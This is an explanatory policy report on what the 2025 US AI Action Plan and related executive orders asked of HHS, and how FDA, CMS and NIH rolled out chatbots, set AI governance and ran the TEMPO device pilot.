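# What Trump's AI Action Plan asked of the US health department, and what the department did

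## What the Action Plan and the executive orders asked of HHS

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the US government department for health, including medical research, drug safety, and insurance for older and poorer Americans. Its agencies, which it calls divisions, do most of its work, and four of them matter for artificial intelligence (AI). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell, and some AI software counts as a device. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, so its payment rules influence what hospitals buy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for much of the country's biomedical research. ONC, the office for health information technology, writes the federal criteria for health record software.

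The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) contains a long list of things the White House wanted federal bodies to do about AI, some of which concern HHS divisions. The plan goes back to Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which President Donald Trump signed on January 23, 2025. Section 4 gave the president's advisers for science and technology, for AI and crypto, and for national security 180 days to submit an action plan, in coordination with the heads of whichever departments they thought relevant. The plan came out on July 23, the day after the 180 days ran out, and the three advisers (Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio) signed its introduction. According to the House Science Committee (2026), the drafters drew on more than 10,000 public comments, and the White House Office of Science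 and Technology Policy (OSTP), which led the drafting, also oversees the implementation.

The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) counts more than 90 recommendations in the plan, which calls them "recommended policy actions". Early on, the plan gives healthcare as an example of a critical sector that is "especially slow to adopt" AI, and it attributes this to distrust, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. It never names HHS, CMS or ONC, and it names FDA and NIH once each. MedCity News (2025) reported that people in the health AI business welcomed the plan overall but said it lacked, among other things, a role for the key healthcare regulators.

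### The plan's actions, sorted by how they reach HHS

The actions that bear most on HHS reach it in four ways.

| Action | Who leads | Where HHS comes in | Main verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naming an HHS division** | | | |
| Regulatory sandboxes or AI Centers of Excellence | Nobody named | FDA, as an example of a regulator that would enable them | "Establish" |
| Genome sequencing of life on federal lands | National Science and Technology Council | NIH, as one of several participants | "Explore" |
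| **Addressed to agencies in general** | | | |
| Removing rules that hinder AI | Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | All agencies | "Identify, revise, or repeal" |
| Frontier language models for staff | Nobody named | All agencies | "Mandate" |
| Weighing states' AI laws in funding | OMB | Agencies with discretionary AI-related funding | "Consider" and "limit" |
| **About healthcare, led by others** | | | |
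| National AI standards by field | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Unnamed; healthcare is an example | "Launch" |
| Test sites for AI in real settings | Energy department and National Science Foundation | Unnamed; healthcare delivery is an example | "Invest" |
| **Touching research funders** | | | |
| Disclosure of datasets that AI models use | Nobody named | Researchers with federal funding, NIH's included | "Require" |
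| Screening of DNA synthesis orders | Nobody named | Institutions with federal research funding | "Require" |

The Action Plan mentions FDA once, in its action on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of a product with some rules relaxed. Researchers and companies could test AI tools quickly, on condition that they share data and results openly. Regulators "such as" FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, would make this possible, with help from NIST. The wording is so loose that a handful of sandboxes for financial products would arguably satisfy it without any action by FDA. The action that mentions NIH has even less to do with healthcare. NIH would join the departments of agriculture, energy and the interior, among others, in exploring whether to sequence the genomes of living things on federal land, as training data for biological AI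 models.

The heavier demands on HHS are in the actions that apply to agencies in general. OMB, the president's budget office, is to work with every agency to find and change anything that "unnecessarily" hinders the development or use of AI, including regulations, guidance documents and policy statements. Because health is heavily regulated, this action probably affects more of HHS than any other. A related action had OSTP ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder them.

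"Mandate" is the strongest verb in these requests, and it applies to an internal matter. The Action Plan calls for a mandate that every employee whose work could benefit from frontier language models (the most capable general-purpose text systems) have access to them and training in their use. It qualifies this with "to the maximum extent practicable" and does not specify who should issue the mandate.

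The Action Plan asks OMB to ensure that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary money, and give less where those rules could make the award less effective. This could affect research and public health grants, but not Medicaid, which is mandatory spending and by far the largest flow of HHS money to the states. Trump addressed state AI laws again in a December 2025 executive order.

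The plan puts other agencies in charge of the actions that mention healthcare by name. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, is to bring together public, private and academic groups in fields such as healthcare to speed up national standards for AI systems and measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. The energy department and the National Science Foundation are to pay for test sites. HHS could take part in both efforts, but the plan doesn't require it to. *Another Piece in the AI Policy Puzzle*, a note for health clients from the law firm Akin Gump, described the plan as recommending real-world evaluation systems "by and for" the health and life sciences industries. That reading is generous, because the action lists healthcare delivery third, after agriculture and transportation. The plan also calls for NIST to publish guidelines that agencies could use to evaluate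 AI systems, and suggests that regulators explore such evaluations "over time" when they apply existing law. FDA is an obvious candidate, but the plan again doesn't name it.

The research actions involve NIH as a funder because they work through grant conditions. Federally funded researchers would have to disclose the datasets their AI models use, unless the data are proprietary or sensitive. A milder action would encourage researchers to release good datasets by having reviewers count past releases when they judge new proposals. The DNA action comes from the plan's biosecurity chapter. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers or print it on benchtop machines, and the plan warns that AI could help malicious people design something dangerous to make in these ways. Institutions with federal research money would therefore have to use suppliers that screen both the sequence and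 the customer, and this requirement would be enforced rather than left to "voluntary attestation".

None of these actions has a date, and the introduction refers only to "near-term execution". Several have a lead office, as the table shows, but four of the nine have no lead, and no HHS official is named for any of them.

### What binds HHS

The Action Plan's recommended policy actions have no legal force by themselves. HHS could have ignored them all without breaking a law, though a secretary whom the president can fire has other reasons to take them seriously.

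An executive order is stronger than the Action Plan. It is a directive from the president that requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* page on one of the 2025 orders explains. The secretary of HHS has to follow it, within the order's own limits. Section 6 of the White House's Executive Order 14179 sets typical limits. Officials carry out the order only as far as existing law and available money allow, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a hospital or software company that thinks HHS has done too little cannot sue under it.

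OMB memoranda turn such orders into procedures for agencies to follow. Section 5(b) of the same order gave the OMB director 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The revised memoranda give HHS duties far more specific than anything in the plan. HHS answers to OMB for those duties, and outsiders generally cannot enforce them.

Neither the president nor the secretary can set aside a statute, because Congress made it. FDA's duty to review certain medical devices comes from statute, so a sandbox cannot simply suspend it. Statute also governs how HHS removes rules. The department can withdraw a guidance document fairly quickly, but to repeal a regulation it normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. A "repeal" under the plan can therefore take anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year.

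### The two orders that gave HHS work

The White House issued Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), on January 31, 2025, almost six months before the plan. The order does not mention AI. Section 3 requires an agency that proposes or issues a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, unless the law forbids it. It also required the total cost of new rules in fiscal year 2025 to be "significantly less than zero". From fiscal year 2026 on, section 4 has OMB set each agency a limit on the costs its rules may add, and that limit can require the agency to reduce costs. An agency also needs OMB's approval to issue a rule that is not in the government's published regulatory agenda.

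Section 5 of the order defines "regulation" to include guidance documents, memoranda and policy statements. On its face, then, a new FDA guidance on AI devices is a regulation, and FDA must identify ten others to repeal unless OMB grants an exemption, as it is meant to do for rules that cost the private sector little. The plan's action on removing rules cites this order and repeats its list of document types, but it concerns only rules that affect AI and sets no quota. The order limits the number and cost of rules whatever their subject, so HHS could comply by repealing ten that have nothing to do with AI. The order's duties fall on "the head of each agency", which at HHS is the secretary, and they recur with every new rule and every budget year.

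On September 30, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14355, *Unlocking Cures for Pediatric Cancer with Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). This is the order that ties HHS to the plan by name, since section 2 places the work on childhood cancer "in alignment with the implementation of America's AI Action Plan". The order gives the lead to the Make America Healthy Again Commission, which Trump created in February 2025 and HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. heads (Stancy and Singman, 2025, *Trump signs executive order to harness AI in fight against childhood cancers*).

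The commission is to begin with the Childhood Cancer Data Initiative, a programme of $50 million a year for ten years that started in 2019 and collects patient data for research. Section 2 points to projects at cancer centres that would

- merge data from several sources into a form AI can analyse, and use AI to choose participants for clinical trials
- predict how a patient will respond to treatment, how the disease will progress and how toxic the treatment will be
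- improve the design of trials and make them easier for patients to join.

Section 3 tasks the NIH director and other officials with finding more money "from existing Federal funds" and encouraging private companies. Under Section 4, Kennedy, the health secretary, "shall work to" finalise standards for exchanging patient data for use with AI, and to see that health records and insurance claims can inform research while patients and parents keep control of their information. Unlike the plan, these sections name the officials responsible. They still set no deadline, though, and "shall work to" requires only effort, so it would be hard to violate.

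### Orders since then

*President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the White House's web page on its AI policy, lists eleven orders from Trump's second term up to June 2026. Only the childhood cancer order is about health. The latest, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about cyber defence and access to powerful models before their release. It assigns HHS no task of its own, but it says the Department of Homeland Security should help operators such as rural hospitals get security tools, and that department's directives for civilian agencies also cover HHS's computers.

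In September 2026 Trump ordered all agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI" and gave the science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Some federal agencies were still saying "AI" in early December (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The new name does not change HHS's earlier tasks. The childhood cancer order takes its definition of AI from a statute, which an executive order cannot rewrite.

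Biosecurity brought a more substantial change for HHS. On July 28, 2026, the White House released a policy that restricts certain research abroad and dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. HHS and NIH both issued statements on it (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). The policy is separate from the Action Plan because it rests on a May 5, 2025 executive order on the safety of biological research, but that executive order also governs the screening of DNA orders.

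### Where the research tasks and the cancer order stand

DNA screening has moved furthest, after a long delay. OSTP released the original framework in April 2024, under President Joe Biden. ASPR, HHS's preparedness division, describes it in *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* as a condition of federal life sciences funding, which required grantees to buy from suppliers that followed it. Trump then revoked the Biden order behind the framework, which left laboratories unsure whether the condition still held. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out in its guidance that NIH and the energy department had already put the condition into their own documents. The order of May 5, 2025, quoted in Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids*, gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. That deadline was eleven days away when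 the Action Plan came out, and OSTP missed it by about fifteen months.

The new national policy appeared on November 5, 2026. Federally funded researchers must now buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from government-approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. The requirements phase in over 340 days, ending in October 2027. The policy is close to what the plan recommended, including the shift from voluntary practice to enforcement. However, NIST was given the job of enforcing it without enough money to do so, and HHS is involved mainly as a funder whose grantees must comply. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* advised research institutions to work out the policy's effects before the purchasing deadlines arrive.

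Biosecurity researchers welcomed the policy with reservations. In 王's account, Kevin Esvelt of MIT said it would make misuse harder, but noted that screening applies only to sequences of 50 base pairs or more, so someone could order shorter pieces from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected that it covers only new machines, not the many already in laboratories. The largest gap is that the policy does not cover buyers without federal money. Closing it would take an act of Congress, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative argued in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that suitable legislative text already exists. A few months earlier, Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, had listed congressional gridlock among the obstacles, but expected that suppliers abroad might adopt screening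 anyway to keep access to American customers.

Much less seems to have been done about dataset disclosure. Since 2023, NIH has required applicants to submit a plan for managing and sharing the data their research generates. The Action Plan's wording is broader because it covers datasets that AI models use, which may well come from elsewhere. No government-wide requirement in those terms seems to have been issued by December 2026, which is perhaps unsurprising because the action had no lead agency or deadline.

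It is hard to track what was done under the childhood cancer order after it was signed. Reuters' *Trump executive order aims to use AI to boost childhood cancer research* (2025) reported an additional $50 million in research grants, citing a White House official, and GovCIO Media's *White House Backs AI-Powered Pediatric Cancer Research* said the order allocated that sum. The order's text contains no new appropriation, and the only $50 million it mentions is the data initiative's yearly budget since 2019. The order also doesn't require Kennedy or the commission to report on what they have done.

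## Getting HHS staff to use AI, and governing that use

The Action Plan's mandate on frontier language models covers both staff access and training, and HHS acted quickly on access. In September 2025 Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill emailed all staff to tell them they were getting ChatGPT, according to 404 Media's *HHS Asks All Employees to Start Using ChatGPT*. O'Neill later linked this step to the plan in his letter at the front of HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, the department's main AI planning document. He quoted the plan's sentence on staff access and wrote that he and the chief information officer, Clark Minor, had followed the president's direction.

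On June 2, 2025, seven weeks before the White House published the AI Action Plan, FDA launched Elsa, a language-model assistant for all its employees, from scientific reviewers to inspectors.

### What staff received

HHS got ChatGPT for almost nothing through OneGov, a programme in which the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, negotiates prices for all agencies. In August 2025, GSA struck a similar deal with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and presented it as advancing the Action Plan (GSA, 2025). HHS added Claude for all staff that December, when Anthropic was offering it to agencies for $1. According to Alder's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*, O'Neill suggested that employees put the same question to both chatbots and compare the answers, and told them there were "minimal restrictions" on the information they could enter. In its privacy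 assessment, *PTA / PIA* (2025), HHS had put the ChatGPT system in the moderate security category, the middle of three federal levels.

On December 1, 2025, FDA also offered staff AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little human intervention. Staff could use them for work such as managing meetings, reviewing products before sale and planning inspections. In May 2026, FDA released Elsa 4.0 and merged more than 40 sources of application data into one platform, HALO. The rest of the department was slower to go beyond chatbots. HHS was still planning a pilot of more advanced tools in June 2026, according to *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots* (Kelley, 2026).

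Most of the published figures on use come from FDA. In December 2025 the agency said, based on internal data, that more than 70% of its staff were voluntarily using Elsa. In April 2026 Kennedy told a House committee that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. These figures don't show that use rose, because the first covers all staff and the second only reviewers. Neither measures how often people use the tools or how good the answers are.

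There is even less evidence of time saved. When FDA launched Elsa, its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, quoted one reviewer, who said that one task that used to take two to three days now took six minutes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the HHS division for public health, cited an internal study of its own pilot of OpenAI's Deep Research tool. CDC judged that 94% of prompts produced successful, high-quality reports, most of them within half an hour.

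Regulatory Focus (2025), a trade publication, interviewed FDA staff just after Elsa's launch and heard mixed reviews. Some found it accurate and useful, while others said it could give wrong answers. An FDA spokesperson said that the agency's AI agents make no regulatory decisions and that staff review and validate all output before it enters an official action, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*. FDA has not published how much time this checking takes.

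The training half of the mandate is harder to assess because HHS does not seem to have published how many employees have completed any of the training. The department cites government-wide courses, courses that some divisions wrote themselves, and a goal of separate training paths for clinicians, regulators, analysts and grants managers.

### Losing Claude, then depending on it

On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The order followed a dispute unrelated to health, in which Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, citing concerns about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

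Trump allowed six months for a phase-out, but HHS cut off access after one weekend. On Monday, March 2, its information office told employees that they could no longer log in to Claude, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*. An agency leader told The Hill that thousands of people had a few hours to save their chats and coding projects. An HHS spokesperson confirmed in Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini remained available.

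The change was probably most disruptive at FDA, where Elsa ran partly on Claude. FDA kept Claude in Elsa for the time being but announced that Gemini would become the main model. An anonymous FDA employee told NOTUS that there was "no substitute" for Claude in study reviews and regulatory writing, and that colleagues had spent a year learning to write prompts for the tools they had. This is one person's opinion, but the switch could plausibly set staff back, since prompts and habits that suit one model often need reworking for another.

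A federal court in California paused the order on March 26, and GSA restored Anthropic's products to its purchasing lists. HHS does not seem to have announced when its own staff got Claude back. By October 19, it was treating Claude as an essential existing service. In a notice that day, it announced an interim award to Anthropic without competition, on the grounds that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*).

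Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Alder that these were fairly general chatbot services and that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. HHS did not respond. Tillipman's objection is hard to dismiss, because HHS had shown in March that it could run without Claude at a few hours' notice, though with some disruption for its staff. HHS plans to replace the interim award with a standing agreement under which several suppliers would compete for orders.

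The Pentagon still classed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk even as other officials became friendlier to the company, according to *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (Alder, 2026). HHS is therefore relying on a supplier that another department is fighting in court.

OpenAI moved its government deal from a flat fee to charges based on use (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). Anthropic followed in October with 40% off use-based prices and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Under the earlier $1 offers, HHS paid the same however much staff used the chatbots, but with use-based charges it pays more as staff use AI more.

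### Rules on what HHS may buy

M-25-22, one of the two OMB memoranda that Executive Order 14179 called for, covers buying AI. HHS said in its strategy that it would follow the memorandum. Its contracts would avoid lock-in to one vendor "through open and portable solutions" and would bar suppliers from training separate models on HHS data without explicit consent. The October notice is in tension with the promise to avoid lock-in.

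Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, issued on the same day as the Action Plan, also limits federal purchases of language models to those that meet two "unbiased AI principles". Truth-seeking requires models to be factually accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality forbids developers to build in partisan judgments on purpose, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of what it calls dogma. Agencies must write the principles into their contracts and can charge a supplier the cost of removing a model that breaches them. OMB issued its guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

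The order affects HHS mainly through its contracts. HHS buys chatbots on terms GSA negotiates, so GSA's wording matters a good deal, and it was still in dispute in August 2026. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to GSA's revised clause, over the principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. HHS does not seem to have rejected or dropped any model under the order. Its one abrupt change of supplier resulted from the Pentagon dispute.

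### The HHS AI Strategy

HHS dated its AI strategy September 30, 2025, and published it on December 4. The department would have had to produce a strategy even without the Action Plan. OMB's other memorandum, M-25-21, which covers how agencies use AI, came out on April 3, 2025, well before the plan, and required large agencies to write an AI strategy within 180 days. That deadline fell on September 30.

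The strategy has five pillars:

1. **Governance and risk management.** HHS will keep an inventory of its AI uses and apply stricter controls to the riskiest.
2. **Infrastructure.** Divisions will share computing power, data, models and test environments.
3. **Workforce.** Staff will get approved tools, training for their role and help desks.
4. **Research.** HHS will favour reproducible methods and, where lawful and safe, open models and datasets.
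5. **Care and public health.** HHS will promote AI for purposes such as clinical decision support and early warnings, starting with priority conditions like cancer and diabetes.

The second pillar is the most ambitious. HHS divisions have mostly built or bought AI separately, and the department says this has led to duplicated spending and poor sharing. To fix this, it proposes "OneHHS", a common store of tools and data that any division could use. CDC could then reuse a model built at NIH, for example. HHS described this infrastructure as "an area of ongoing development", so in late 2025 it was largely a plan.

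O'Neill heads an AI Governance Board of senior leaders from the divisions. HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) gives the board oversight of "all major decisions related to AI". HHS expects the board to meet at least twice a year. Two meetings would leave little time for all those decisions, so much of the work presumably falls to Minor, the acting chief AI officer, and to the divisions.

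Each pillar comes with "metric examples". They include the share of high-impact uses with completed assessments, the percentage of time saved in each role, and deaths from sepsis. None has a starting value, a numerical target or a date, so an outsider could not use them to show that HHS had fallen short. HHS has also not committed to reporting them.

The strategy is mostly the document M-25-21 required, with the Action Plan's priorities worked in. In its press release, HHS (2025) said that the strategy delivers on the plan, the executive orders and OMB's guidance, but also that it focuses on internal operations "as directed by OMB". The strategy's closing note cites only the two memoranda. The workforce pillar directly addresses the plan's mandate, and the support for open models, better datasets and test environments matches other parts of the plan. On regulation, HHS offered little beyond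 a line about streamlining AI regulation in care delivery, and it proposed no regulatory sandbox.

### Counting the uses

HHS publishes a yearly inventory of its current and planned AI uses. It reported 163 uses for 2023 and 271 for fiscal 2024, a rise of 66%. In the strategy, it projected growth of about 70% for fiscal 2025, which implies roughly 460 uses. In the compliance plan, which the same office issued on the same day, it wrote that the number "may nearly double", which would have meant about 540.

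The inventory published in January 2026 listed 447 uses, up 65% from 2024 and the most of any agency, according to Government Executive (2026). That was close to the strategy's projection, but the comparison is a little loose because 16 of the 271 uses in 2024 were already retired, by HHS's own breakdown. No later inventory seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

FDA's count of AI uses grew fastest, by 148%, compared with 87% at CDC, 78% at CMS and 51% at NIH, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center analysis covered in Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*. But a use can be anything from a plan to a tool thousands of people use daily, and over half of the 2025 entries were pilots or had not started, according to FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'*. One entry that had not started was an agent for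 answering public records requests in a single division. By late November 2026, HHS was testing AI on such requests, according to Robles (2026), *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website*.

The growth coincided with deep staff cuts. NIH lost more than 4,000 people in about a year, leaving roughly 17,000, while its AI uses rose from 82 to 124, according to Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026). FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026). The HHS Office for Civil Rights gave "staffing shortages" as its reason for trying ChatGPT in investigations. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the shortages were perhaps "of their own making". HHS did not reply to FedScoop's questions. The cuts leave fewer experienced people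 to check what the tools produce, but the timing doesn't prove that HHS is replacing people with AI, since its count of AI uses was rising just as fast before the cuts.

Only one entry in the inventory gave the location of a privacy impact assessment. The law requires these assessments for systems that collect personal information, and generally requires agencies to make them public. The inventory also left out the link to xAI's chatbot Grok on RealFood.gov, an HHS website that directs visitors to AI for answers to their health questions.

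### Controls on high-impact AI

M-25-21 reserves its strictest rules for high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that some kinds of use qualify, among them medical devices and biometric identification. Officials can rule that a particular use does not meet the definition after all, but they have to keep a record of the decision. For a use that does qualify, the agency must

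1. test the system before deployment, in conditions close to real use
2. write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, its data and its possible harms, and have someone outside the project review it
3. monitor the system for poor performance and harm once it is running
4. train the people who operate it and keep a human able to step in
5. offer people affected by a decision a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal
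6. take account of feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to meet these requirements or stop using the system. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a specific use by finding in writing that meeting it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work. HHS accepted the deadline in its compliance plan, promised that divisions would switch off any tool that didn't comply by then, and said it would write a standard waiver procedure during fiscal 2026.

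These commitments cover few of HHS's AI uses. HHS marked only two of its 447 uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. The share was 23% at the Department of Homeland Security, 36% at the Justice Department and 59% at Veterans Affairs, which also provides healthcare. One of the two HHS uses would verify the identity of adults who apply to care for unaccompanied migrant children. The other is an identity-proofing tool at CMS. HHS listed both as not yet deployed, but according to the CMS tool's own entry, a contractor began using it in 2024.

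HHS presumed that 13 more uses were high-impact, then decided they were not. Two involve migrant children. One, built with Palantir, extracts details about separated parents from border agency notices. HHS had labelled it safety-impacting in 2024, under the Biden administration's similar scheme. The other extracts data from reports about the safety of children who have left the government's care. A very similar 2024 entry described AI recommending which reports to handle first, but the 2025 entry does not mention prioritising. HHS said it ruled out both uses because the tools only extract data and so are not a principal basis for any decision.

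That reasoning is defensible for software that only copies names into a table. It is weaker if staff use the result to decide which child's case to open first, and the inventory doesn't give enough detail to tell whether they do. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology asked whether this was "a faithful reading of the definition or an opportunistic reading", and complained that the justifications are two sentences long. HHS did not answer repeated questions from FedScoop. A low count doesn't by itself show a problem, since NASA marked one use out of 425, but NASA, unlike HHS, doesn't run clinics or look after children.

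HHS has published little about what happened at the April deadline. HealthLeaders pointed out that the department's inventory data did not show how it monitors tools for harm, handles appeals or uses feedback. HHS also does not seem to have released a list of waivers or of systems it switched off.

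## Sandboxes, standards and evaluation for health AI

For AI that reaches patients, the Action Plan's main new idea is the regulatory sandbox. In software, a sandbox is a closed environment for testing code. In policy, it is a temporary exemption that lets a company try a product on the public. The company can then use the data to improve its product, and the regulator can use them to adjust its rules, as Mak (2025), in *Trump is all-in on AI sandboxes. Do they work?*, explained. A sandbox has five parts:

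- an entry test that decides which products may take part
- a specific rule that the regulator relaxes for them
- a time limit
- supervision, with the power to stop the trial
- a duty to report what happens to the regulator.

Utah, for example, gave the ElizaChat platform 12 months to test mental health chatbots. The Action Plan also calls for participants to share data and results openly. It lists "AI Centers of Excellence" as an alternative to sandboxes but doesn't define them. FDA has had a Digital Health Center of Excellence since 2020, so on a generous reading it had already met that part of the recommendation.

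Sandboxes differ from several similar arrangements. A technical test environment relaxes no rules, because the public doesn't use the product there. The shared testbeds in the HHS AI Strategy are test environments of this kind, and the strategy never mentions sandboxes. A payment pilot changes what an insurer pays for but doesn't change the safety rules. Ordinary enforcement discretion relaxes a rule, but usually for a whole class of products, with no end date and no reporting requirement. FDA has treated many low-risk health apps this way for more than a decade.

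Three HHS programmes have something in common with a sandbox, but only FDA's TEMPO comes close to the definition.

| | TEMPO (FDA) | ACCESS (CMS) | WISeR (CMS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry test** | FDA weighs each device's risk and likely benefit | Care organisations apply to CMS | CMS chose six technology companies |
| **Rule relaxed** | Authorisation before sale, and possibly others | Usual Medicare payment rules | None for AI; adds a check on doctors' requests |
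| **Dates** | Since January 2026; no fixed end | July 2026 to June 2036 | January 2026 to December 2031 |
| **Supervision** | FDA can withdraw the exemption | CMS can expel participants | CMS oversees vendors; clinicians make refusals |
| **Published so far** | Devices and their intended uses | Participants; outcomes to follow | Vendors and services covered |

### How TEMPO works

A company normally needs FDA authorisation to sell a digital device as a way to improve patients' health. FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a notice of December 8, 2025, lets some companies ask the agency not to enforce this requirement. They can also ask for relief from the rules on experimental devices, informed consent and ethics review boards. FDA settles the terms for each device individually.

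The exemption applies only to care that FDA expects ACCESS, a Medicare payment model, to cover. A company that offers the same device to anyone else still needs authorisation, according to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. The device must also be for outpatients who are under a clinician's supervision and have a listed chronic condition, such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic musculoskeletal pain or depression.

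To join the pilot, a manufacturer must show that its device is adequately safe, works as designed and can reasonably be expected to help patients. Authorisation requires more than this. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* warns that the agency has not yet evaluated how effective the selected devices are for these uses. Participants collect data on real patients and share them with FDA, which expects manufacturers to use the data to apply for authorisation. They also propose a schedule for reporting adverse events and new risks, such as every six months.

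The time limit is the weakest part. FDA can narrow or withdraw the exemption if safety concerns arise or a company misses its milestones, but the law firm ArentFox Schiff pointed out in *Staying on TEMPO* that FDA has not defined how long the exemption lasts. Another firm, Morgan Lewis (2025), complained that the pilot lacked concrete detail about the benefits of taking part. TEMPO also lacks the open sharing that the Action Plan asked for. Manufacturers must give their data to FDA, but the notice doesn't commit anyone to publishing it.

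FDA started accepting statements of interest on January 2, 2026, and chose the first participant, the glucose sensor company Dexcom, on July 22. Three more had joined by August 21, Becker's Behavioral Health reported in *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. Cadence makes a tool that helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication, SonderMind has an app for depression and anxiety, and Limbic offers therapy by telephone. The pilot has room for about 40 participants, ten in each of four clinical areas.

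### One device in the pilot

Limbic's device, Unpacked, is probably the boldest of the four. Patients with depression or anxiety receive scheduled 20-minute phone calls in which an AI voice delivers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. The calls also work on a landline. Limbic's clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over.

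Limbic is based in London, and TEMPO is for American manufacturers, but FDA counts a company as American if it has a US legal entity with a federal tax number and keeps the required device records at a registered US facility. To join ACCESS, Limbic set up its own medical group, which became a Medicare provider. In Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, said the company sent FDA more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies.

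The best public evidence on the device is a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices past FDA, summarised it in *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical* (2026). In the study, 227 volunteers with problems such as low mood or worry each had one session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model inside Limbic's software. That software screens what the patient says, sends risky cases to a human and checks each reply before the patient hears it. Without knowing who or what had led each session, 22 clinicians rated the transcripts. Limbic's version averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapist competence, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary model, and also scored higher than the human therapists.

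These results are impressive, but as Innolitics cautions, the study rated single sessions and did not measure whether anyone got better. The volunteers had also said they were not at risk of harming themselves. Unpacked also excludes people with suicidal thoughts, but a patient with depression can develop them during treatment. Limbic's detector for such messages had an F1 score of 0.69, where 1 would mean it caught every risky message and raised no false alarms. The score alone doesn't show how many risky messages the detector missed. Clinicians are a second safeguard, though their real-time alerts presumably depend on the same kind of software.

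Medicare patients could use Unpacked from late August 2026. No results from them seem to have come out by early December.

### The two Medicare models

ACCESS pays organisations a recurring amount to manage a patient's chronic condition, and the payment depends on results. In the first period, an organisation receives full payment only if at least half of its patients meet all their targets, according to Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model*. For someone with high blood pressure, the target might be a drop of 10 mmHg. The model began on July 5, 2026, and its first cohort had more than 150 participants, according to the consulting firm Milliman (2026).

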